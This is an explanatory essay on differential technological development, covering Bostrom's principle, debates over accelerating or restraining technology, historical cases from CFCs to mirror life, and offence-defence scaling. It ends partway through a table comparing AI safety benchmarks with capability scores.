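# Differential technological development and the concentration of power

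## What does it mean to steer technology instead of speeding it up or stopping it?

Differential technological development is the proposal to slow down technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that lower it, especially those that protect people against other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Others have called the same idea "differential technology development" and "risk-sensitive innovation". Bostrom's first examples were biological weapons and molecular machines, but much of the debate today is about artificial intelligence.

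Differential technological development is a proposal about the order in which technologies arrive. A country could follow it and make faster, slower or unchanged progress overall. This makes the proposal hard to place in the usual debate over technology, which is mostly about speed.

### Full speed, restraint, and a change of order

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement to speed up technology got its name in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Its followers want technology to advance as fast as possible with little restraint. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from physics, arguing that life emerged because matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. The movement's manifesto, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, adds that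 the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". This physics might explain why growth happens, but it gives no reason to think that growth is safe.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a more worldly case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth has only three sources (population, natural resources and technology) and that only technology can supply it forever. He claims that every material problem, including those technology causes, has a technological solution, citing the Green Revolution for hunger and vaccines for pandemics. He therefore believes that delay kills people, and he calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a technology should not be used until it is shown to be safe, for holding back civilian nuclear power.

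Andreessen's strongest argument against steering comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The people closest to each problem know the most about it, so a central body that picks which technologies to favour will pick badly, and steering requires somebody to make some of those choices. Andreessen's list of past successes is weaker evidence, because in each case people survived the problem long enough to invent the remedy, while Bostrom writes about dangers that allow no second try. The list also includes vaccines, which an advocate of steering would want to speed up.

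People at the other end would slow technology across the board, or stop parts of it. They don't need to sort good inventions from bad. If institutions and moral understanding improve more slowly than tools do, slowing the development of tools gives the rest of society time to catch up. The writer Brian Tomasik holds roughly this view, according to a survey of the terminology by the research group Convergence Analysis. He thinks technology as a whole raises risk on average, with caveats, and tentatively favours advancing the social sciences and cosmopolitan attitudes ahead of it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers a complete halt unrealistic and thinks that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe.

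In practice, people mix these positions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, according to the New York Times report by Isaac (2026), *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Amodei's call combines restraint with a change in the order of development, because he asked for slower growth in what AI models can do "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Altman says "pacing" does not mean stopping, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

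### Bostrom's definition and the reason for it

Bostrom prefers steering technology to banning it because bans are hard to enforce completely. He argued in 2002 that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. Technologies that need no rare materials or big factories are the hardest to stop. An imperfect ban is good enough for some hazards, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little illegal production does little harm. But a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom concluded that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order.

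The same worry appears in current AI policy. Eight months before the call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to convince them to stop. His September plan includes an attempt to coordinate with those governments, though he acknowledges this would be hard.

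Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mostly by making them expensive to develop rather than through outright prohibition. If Nielsen is right, politics can partly create or destroy a technology's commercial potential, and partial bans are one way to steer technology.

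In 2002, Bostrom defined differential technological development as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to accelerate the implementation of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". When he restated the principle in 2019, he replaced "implementation" with "development" and singled out technologies that raise the level of existential risk. He also counted protection against natural dangers as well as against other technologies, so a system for deflecting asteroids clearly qualifies, and he applied the principle to disasters well short of extinction.

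The first change could matter because a laboratory can develop a method that nobody ever uses. A policy aimed at implementation can therefore leave research alone, but one aimed at development affects research directly. Bostrom presents the later wording as the 2002 principle, though, so the change may just be loose phrasing.

He also answers the e/acc claim that nothing can stop technology. Even if every possible invention will eventually be made, the timing matters, because a defence does more good if it comes before the weapon than after it, and because a society may be better able to cope with a dangerous invention in one decade than in another.

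### An earlier version

Drexler (1986) published much of this in *Engines of Creation*, sixteen years before the term appeared. He imagined assemblers, machines small enough to build objects molecule by molecule, some of which could copy themselves. He expected the danger to come before the defense, since a destructive self-copying machine is much easier to design than a system that can stop it, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system".

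Drexler proposed several tactics for whoever built assemblers first. This "leading force" would release only limited assemblers that make a fixed range of products. Scientists could run experiments in sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that burn their own contents if anyone breaks in. The leading force might also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. These measures would give it time to build "active shields", automated defences that hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

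Drexler considered ways to stop research altogether and rejected them. Scientists who abstain leave the work to others, and a national ban gives the lead to a more repressive state. A treaty would fail on verification, because inspectors can't find microscopic machines or software the way they can count reactors. Enforcement by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries. He did accept "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would postpone threats until defences are ready.

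Drexler had already applied Bostrom's principle to nanotechnology and AI, though not under that name. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites Drexler, as Nielsen notes, and extends the idea to technology in general. In a 1990 afterword, Drexler wrote that serious work on nanotechnology should begin sooner, because starting early from a poorer technical base would slow progress and leave more years for public debate. Economists have a related literature on "directed technical change", which a reader's comment on the Convergence Analysis post describes as mostly about how different technologies affect wage inequality.

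### Weapons, defences and the time between them

A protective technology is one that lowers the risk from another technology. It can be a defence, such as a vaccine; a safety feature, such as a built-in limit on how often a machine copies itself; or a safer substitute, such as a refrigerant that does not damage the ozone layer.

Real research can be hard to classify as protective or harmful. Bostrom described Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control pest mice and accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half the vaccinated ones. Their work was dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve protective and harmful purposes. A similar alteration might make human smallpox deadlier. The work also shifted the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm with the available technology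 compared with preventing it, because a vaccine now failed in half the animals that received it.

The researchers' results soon appeared in the open scientific literature. This is an example of diffusion, the spread of knowledge, capability or control from leaders to others. Bostrom thinks that once many people share a technology, its further spread is extremely hard to prevent. Nielsen agrees but points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018, the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. Skill that depends on rare machinery spreads much more slowly than a recipe that can be sent anywhere in a day.

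Stopping diffusion entirely can lead to concentration of power, where one person, company or government can impose its will with no effective check. But diffusion and concentration of power are not exact opposites, because a dozen laboratories can keep a method to themselves while courts and rivals still restrain each of them.

The window of vulnerability is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of a sufficient defence. Bostrom says the window opens with the discovery and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or when society loses the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the window stays open, as Bostrom suspects may be the case with nuclear weapons.

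### The urn

The 2019 paper also compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that draws it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck. An atomic bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and he asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough.

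The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, policing and global governance are weak, and some people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sorts the possible black balls into types and discusses remedies that include far more intensive policing.

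The simple version of the urn metaphor leaves no room for steering, because no one can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom therefore amends it. The balls have textures that give some clue to their colour, and elastic bands join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. A crowd of prospectors reaches into the urn instead of a single careful hand, all competing for gold, glory and citations.

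### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a method for making a dangerous pathogen arrives in year 10, and a platform that can quickly produce a vaccine against any such pathogen arrives in year 18. In each year in between, if nobody has yet used the method to cause a catastrophe, there is a 2% chance that someone will. Once the platform exists, the chance is zero. The chance of catastrophe over a gap of *n* years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

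| Policy | Pathogen method | Vaccine platform | Window | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Year 10 | Year 18 | 8 years | about 15% |
| Delay the method by four years | Year 14 | Year 18 | 4 years | about 8% |
| Advance the platform by four years | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 years | about 8% |
| Do both | Year 14 | Year 14 | none | 0% |

The two middle rows come out equal, but the policies have different effects. Delay moves the whole window later, which leaves four more years to prepare hospitals or screen laboratory staff, but also postpones any good use of the method by four years. Advancing the platform still lets the danger begin in year 10, but it also brings earlier protection against natural diseases. Convergence Analysis expects it to meet less resistance, since people generally like new technology and dislike losing funding or access to knowledge.

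Delaying one technology can also delay another, which reduces the benefit. If the method and the vaccine platform depend on the same basic biology, a four-year delay to the method might delay the platform by two years. The window would then last six years, and the risk would be about 11%. If the platform is also delayed by four years, the window doesn't get any shorter. And if no vaccine platform is possible, delaying the method only postpones the danger. Bostrom concedes that steering alone does not solve a problem in which defence stays much harder than attack.

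Doubling the speed of all research moves the two arrivals to years 5 and 9 and shrinks the window between them to four years. Halving the speed moves them to years 20 and 36, with a sixteen-year window and a risk of about 28%. Accelerationists therefore have a point if the danger builds up with each calendar year. If the danger comes mostly from invention, such as an accident during the first experiments, a shorter window helps much less.

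### The conflict with concentrated power

The delay in the table depends on somebody being able to impose it. To keep a useful and profitable method from everyone for four years, an authority would have to find the people working on it in every country that has the skills and make them stop. In 2002 Bostrom accepted that in an extreme case a powerful nation or coalition might have to use force against a state that refused. Drexler thought that only universal policing could suppress independent development indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the threat if governments of the present kind ran it. But he also expected progress to give the first builders of assemblers and advanced AI "a concentration of power greater than any in history", so both restricting a technology and leaving it unrestricted can put too much power in a few hands. Rivals who expect to gain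 such power have a strong reason to keep any lead they have. Speeding up defences requires less coercion, and the d/acc programme favours defences that also spread power. However, Nielsen points out that using technology to solve the problems technology creates still shifts power towards the people who build it.

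## Can anyone change the order in which technologies arrive?

Steering technological development is pointless if nobody can change when a technology arrives, and many scientists and investors think nobody can. They argue that if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will build it, and that a country or company that holds back only gives up its place to a less careful rival.

### Why "eventually" leaves room for steering

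Bostrom accepts much of this argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far exceed human intelligence, he proposes the technological completion conjecture. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, this is the idea that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological efforts continue.

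The conjecture does not cover timing, so a defence could still arrive before or after the weapon it protects against. Steering is an attempt to change that order. The proviso also matters because a civilization that destroys itself stops doing research, so if the weapon comes first, the defence may never arrive.

Bostrom also notices that people apply the futility argument selectively. Scientists often say that cutting a field's budget is useless because others will do the work anyway, but they almost never apply the same reasoning to budget increases. A defender could reply that a country funds research to win the industry for itself, whether or not the world gets the technology any sooner. That is a fair reason to want the funding, but the funding could still affect when the technology arrives.

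The futility argument is strongest against restraint by a single developer. Suppose three laboratories would finish a dangerous technology in years 5, 6 and 9. The technology arrives one year later if the leader quits, and four years later if the two fastest both quit. Restraint by one developer delays the technology by roughly that developer's lead over the next, which is very little in a crowded field.

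### Levers and conditions

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt at a full academic account of when steering technological development can work. The final version was published as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). The paper looks at how technologies affect one another and sorts protective technologies into defences, safety technologies and substitutes.

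Defences, safety technologies and substitutes act on a danger at different points. A defence limits the damage after somebody has used the dangerous technology, so it doesn't need the cooperation of that technology's makers. A safety technology changes the dangerous product itself, so the product's makers have to adopt it. A substitute offers the same benefit in another way and takes away some of the dangerous technology's profit, which weakens the futility argument because that argument depends on the profit.

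The paper identifies government research funding, regulation, philanthropic funding and companies' own policies as ways to change the order in which technologies arrive. Funding can speed up a vaccine that no company expects to sell, but withdrawing funding does little to slow a field that has private investors. Regulation can slow those investors, though usually only within one country.

Differential technological development is useful only if people can foresee or identify a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable". A few successes are enough to support this modest claim, which leaves open how often steering would work on the technologies that matter most.

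### The Collingridge dilemma

People can usually change a technology easily while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and advised preferring decisions that people can later reverse.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks people can get more foresight than this. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which would show where the dangerous ones are and what they depend on. He compares this to how a car mechanic can know which groups of parts are likely to fail without knowing the specifications of every part.

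However, nobody can learn from technologies that don't exist yet the way a mechanic learns from thousands of broken cars. Ćirković answers sceptics with a list of experts who wrongly declared things impossible, including Orville Wright, who said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. The list shows that people should be slow to call the map impossible, but it also shows that leading experts can badly misjudge their own field, which is a problem for anybody drawing the map. A public map would also help people looking for a weapon.

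### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, went on sale around 1930 as refrigerants and were later used in spray cans. BRINK points out that they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and that the stability that made them attractive also let them reach the ozone layer intact. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight would break CFCs apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

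The first version of the treaty only required richer countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments ended nearly all production in those countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Governments have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty covers.

Several things made this easier. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The same companies could sell the replacements, so a ban gave them a new market. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Cheating also left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

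This succeeded in replacing a technology, but only more than forty years after the technology arrived. Many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

### Subsidised solar power

Sandbrink and colleagues start with the example of low-emission energy, and solar power is probably the clearest case of people deliberately bringing a technology forward. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the world's total installed capacity has doubled, a rate at which ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Adjusted for inflation, panels cost around $100 per watt in 1976 and about 40 cents in 2019.

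A subsidy can push an industry along this curve by creating buyers before the product is competitive. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers then built huge factories to meet this demand.

The curve alone doesn't prove that subsidies lowered the price, since cheaper panels also attract more buyers. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. If that is roughly right, governments made solar power cheap years earlier than it would otherwise have been, without prohibiting anything. But a cheap substitute doesn't automatically displace the older technology. Carbon dioxide emissions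 from fossil fuels still reached a record high in 2024.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Bans on cloning people followed quickly, with a European protocol in 1998 and a British law in 2001. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

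The obstacles to human cloning seem to be only partly technical. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported two live monkeys cloned from fetal cells, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. At that failure rate, most doctors would refuse to try cloning people, even if it were legal. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have other treatments.

So the bans probably deserve only part of the credit. The United States never passed a federal ban, and nobody has shown that a child has been cloned there either. A similar norm failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the twins were born.

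### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

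In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments were suspicious, but equipment for growing dangerous microbes looks much like equipment for making vaccines, and they could not demand an inspection. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors after 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992. South Africa's government also ran a secret programme in the 1980s, as two biosecurity researchers note in Think Global Health.

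Restraint on nuclear weapons has worked somewhat better. In January 1946, governments resolved to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but the United States had already used the bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the treaties that followed limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not entirely prevent it.

### Mirror life

All these efforts at restraint began after the technology, or a close relative of it, existed. Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of life's molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA of right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

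In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could still feed, because some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

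They also think that speeding up defences would not be enough. Doctors might give new antibiotics to patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. Built-in safety features wouldn't solve the problem either, since anyone who had a mirror bacterium with these features could remove them fairly easily. This leaves delaying or preventing the creation of mirror bacteria as the main option. Fortunately, the useful products are individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists can make those without a living organism.

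Some of the scientists who signed the warning had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped by mid-2025. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had also signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. This partly avoided Collingridge's dilemma, because the scientists worked out the danger from known biology at least a decade before anyone could build the organism, when few careers and no industry depended on it.

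Binding rules have come more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. The policy can't stop purely private work without a new law, and it generally allows research done only on computers. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

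The American policy also shows how a broad restriction can halt useful research. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025 while it prepared the rules, and Huxiu reports that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

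Scientists disagree about where to draw the line in research that could lead to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell, could make useful molecules cheaper to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists treat it as a red line. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the line should be well before the final step, because even a small violation of a line drawn at that step would put the world at risk.

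The chemist David Perrin doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. The antibiotics would help patients but not wild plants and animals. The evidence on immune responses matters more, and researchers can study those responses further without making a mirror organism. If Perrin is right, the world will still lose little by waiting, since mirror bacteria would probably bring few benefits.

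Mirror life does not exist yet. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to thirty years. The restraint is real, but it hasn't faced a serious test, because nobody has yet had to give up something they could make.

### Which attempts succeed?

| Case | Result so far | Substitute | Producers | Visible violations | Military value |
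|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Near-complete phase-out | Yes | Few large companies | Yes, in the air | Low |
| Solar power | Much cheaper, probably years sooner | Solar is the substitute | Many | No ban to violate | Low |
| Human cloning | No confirmed case | Other fertility treatments | Potentially many clinics | Only if someone reveals the child's origin | Very low |
| Soviet biological weapons | Secret expansion | Nuclear weapons | One state was enough | Rarely | High in Soviet eyes |
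| Mirror life | No known attempts | Chemical synthesis | Few capable laboratories | Uncertain | Low, except to extremists |

A good substitute helps because people can comply without giving up much. But it isn't always enough, since the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and still wanted biological ones. When there are few producers, there are fewer parties to persuade and no close rival is ready to take over. Being able to detect violations matters most when each side would comply only if it could check on the other. Compliance is harder to secure when a technology has military value, because a state that fears falling behind has a reason to cheat and to hide it.

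By these standards, advanced AI is a much harder case than CFCs. It helps that few companies build the most capable models. But these models could bring large profits and military advantages, they have no obvious substitute, and outsiders can't tell what a data centre is running just by looking at it.

However, five cases can't establish a rule, and these five are not a random sample. Writers on steering tend to pick famous successes and failures. They miss projects that ended quietly when a funder lost interest, and counting those would make steering look more effective. They also miss secret programmes that nobody has exposed. Without the defectors and Yeltsin's admission, the Soviet case might now be counted as a success for the treaty.

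The features in the table also tend to occur together. CFCs had substitutes, few producers, visible violations and little military value, so their case can't show which of these mattered. Some successes may have needed no policy at all, as cloning suggests. A fairer test would be to list every technology that somebody seriously tried to delay, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow them all. Mirror life belongs on such a list, but its result may be decades away.

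## How can one tell a protective technology from a dangerous one?

Steering technology toward safety works only if people can tell which technologies reduce danger and which add to it, and even well-informed people can misjudge this. CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, looked like a clear gain in safety for more than forty years because they replaced toxic refrigerants such as ammonia. Anyone who tried to steer technology in 1930 would probably have sped up their development.

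Nielsen asks whether differential technological development is a useful category at all. He thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology raises or lowers risk. But Bostrom's idea is meant to guide long-term investment in new technologies, and Nielsen finds their effect on risk much harder to judge. He also worries that funders who already use the idea to decide what to fund may create more problems than they solve.

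### Nielsen's hard cases

Nielsen gives five examples. When he discusses such cases with thoughtful people, they often say the answer is obvious but disagree about what it is.

A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and hit back, such as missiles on submarines. It can destroy a country, but its purpose is to deter other countries from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks its effect depends on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the owner could use it to strike first. When Ronald Reagan proposed a seemingly defensive missile shield in the 1980s, many analysts said it would protect the United States from retaliation, which would make an American first strike more likely and might provoke the Soviet Union into acting rashly. If they were right, people were safer with second-strike forces and no missile shield.

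Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with advanced AI. They might also let a company or government influence or even dominate the people who use them.

A government could use a vaccine as part of an attack by protecting its own people, withholding the vaccine from others, and spreading the disease. Nielsen still considers vaccines clearly protective on balance. The example is a fairly weak case against vaccines, because most of the danger comes from the plan to spread the disease.

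His last example is geoengineering, the deliberate changing of the climate, for instance by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some people see it as a remedy for global warming, but the climate scientist Alan Robock warns that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large part of humanity. Nielsen says that Bostrom treated geoengineering as obviously offensive in 2019. But Bostrom warned only against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own, so the two sides may partly be talking about different technologies.

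Bostrom's 2002 list is probably better evidence for Nielsen's point. Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He expected humanity to face its dangers sooner or later, and he thought superintelligence could quickly produce defences against molecular machines, while molecular machines would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call work on it protective, though he finds it plausible that people will need it to develop other defences.

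Bostrom also recommended surveillance, because it makes regulations easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

### Why people disagree about the same technology

Technologies are hard to classify mainly because many are dual use, their effects depend on who holds them, and those effects change when other technologies arrive.

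Even a single skill can be dual-use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that an AI model that can teach chemistry can also help someone misuse it. They add that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help anybody design a weapon. By that standard a useless tool is always the safest, so a fair judgement also has to count the harm a capable tool prevents.

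Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it matters who holds a technology. He called advances that help attack and defence equally "neutral", unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case they are an advantage. But almost every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals will classify the same laboratory in opposite ways. They might try to judge each other by the kinds of forces they build. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reports that scholars disagree about whether this can work, because an aggressor has good reason to hide its plans.

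Whether a technology is protective or dangerous can depend on other technologies. A missile shield, for example, would have been pointless before long-range missiles. Once two countries have thousands of these missiles, a shield may upset the balance between the two. If both countries then dismantled nearly all their missiles, a shield could protect each country against a few that the other had secretly kept.

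### Laser enrichment

A rule can fail even when everyone agrees which use of a technology is dangerous. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that most reactors and many bombs rely on. Most power reactors need fuel that is about 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%. Lasers that act only on uranium-235 could separate it more cheaply than older methods, perhaps in a smaller building that is easier to hide. Bostrom advised people not to work on laser separation.

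Suppose ten teams are developing laser enrichment, nine of them for reactor fuel and one for a secret weapons programme. An international ban would stop the nine, because companies such as GE and Hitachi need licences and customers. The secret team would ignore it, so the ban would end 90% of the work without reducing the danger. Secret laser enrichment has happened before. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, without telling international inspectors.

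The ban could still help if the secret team relies on the other nine. Weapons programmes can hire engineers from civilian industry and buy from its suppliers, and a successful commercial plant would show them that the method is worth the money. So whether to ban laser enrichment depends largely on how much a weapons programme would learn from civilian industry.

### What happens when both sides spend more

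The quantity of a technology can matter as much as its type. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Its main example is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use to break into a computer.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*, as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

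| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra searching gives the attacker more ways in. As both search more, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border but a large enough one can cover all of it.

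A tool that automatically finds software flaws is hard to classify because it can help attackers while it is weak and defenders once it is strong, even though its purpose stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites such tools as an example of defensive AI that malicious users can also exploit, and warns that the effect on the offence-defence balance is sometimes unpredictable.

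The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If programmers add them faster than defenders find them, the system may never reach the bottom of the table. The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools and find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table suggests.

Defenders also have to look for flaws. If the attacker finds five and the defender doesn't look, the attacker can use all five instead of an average of 2.5. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that organisations lagging behind the leading technology companies can't be relied on to invest as much in security as those companies do.

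Some defences may never overtake offence, even as both sides build more weapons. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with an 80% chance of hitting. If the enemy launches ten missiles, two get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, twenty get through. To reverse this trend, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might reverse it, since drones can hover and coordinate, but are far from certain.

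### Safety research that makes AI more capable

AI companies often train models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give answers that get higher ratings. This makes models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous material, but it also makes them more useful, which helps the company sell them and pay for more powerful ones.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* defends methods of this kind. An alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make an AI behave as people intend. When the tax is negative, the safe choice benefits the developer, so even a company that cares only about profit will make it. Developers may never adopt a method that protects people perfectly but makes the product much worse. The post concedes that training on human feedback is an imperfect method that probably won't work for much more advanced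 systems.

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. For example, tools for understanding how a model works internally also help developers build the next one faster. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* defends deliberately speeding up the AI abilities that help with safety research, arguing that the side effects are small compared with the benefits.

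These claims can all be true, because a project can speed up both safety and capability. The disagreement is mainly about how much it speeds up each. Suppose a project brings safety research forward by a month and AI capabilities forward by three days. If losing a month of preparation does ten times as much harm as gaining a month of safety research does good, the project's harm equals its benefit. Whether people support the project then depends on whether they guess that the ratio is lower or higher than ten.

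Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure part of this overlap in *Safetywashing* by checking whether more capable chat models also did better on safety tests. They gave each of 26 models a single capability score, based on twelve tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. A correlation of 1 means the capability score and the safety test rank the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order.

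| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
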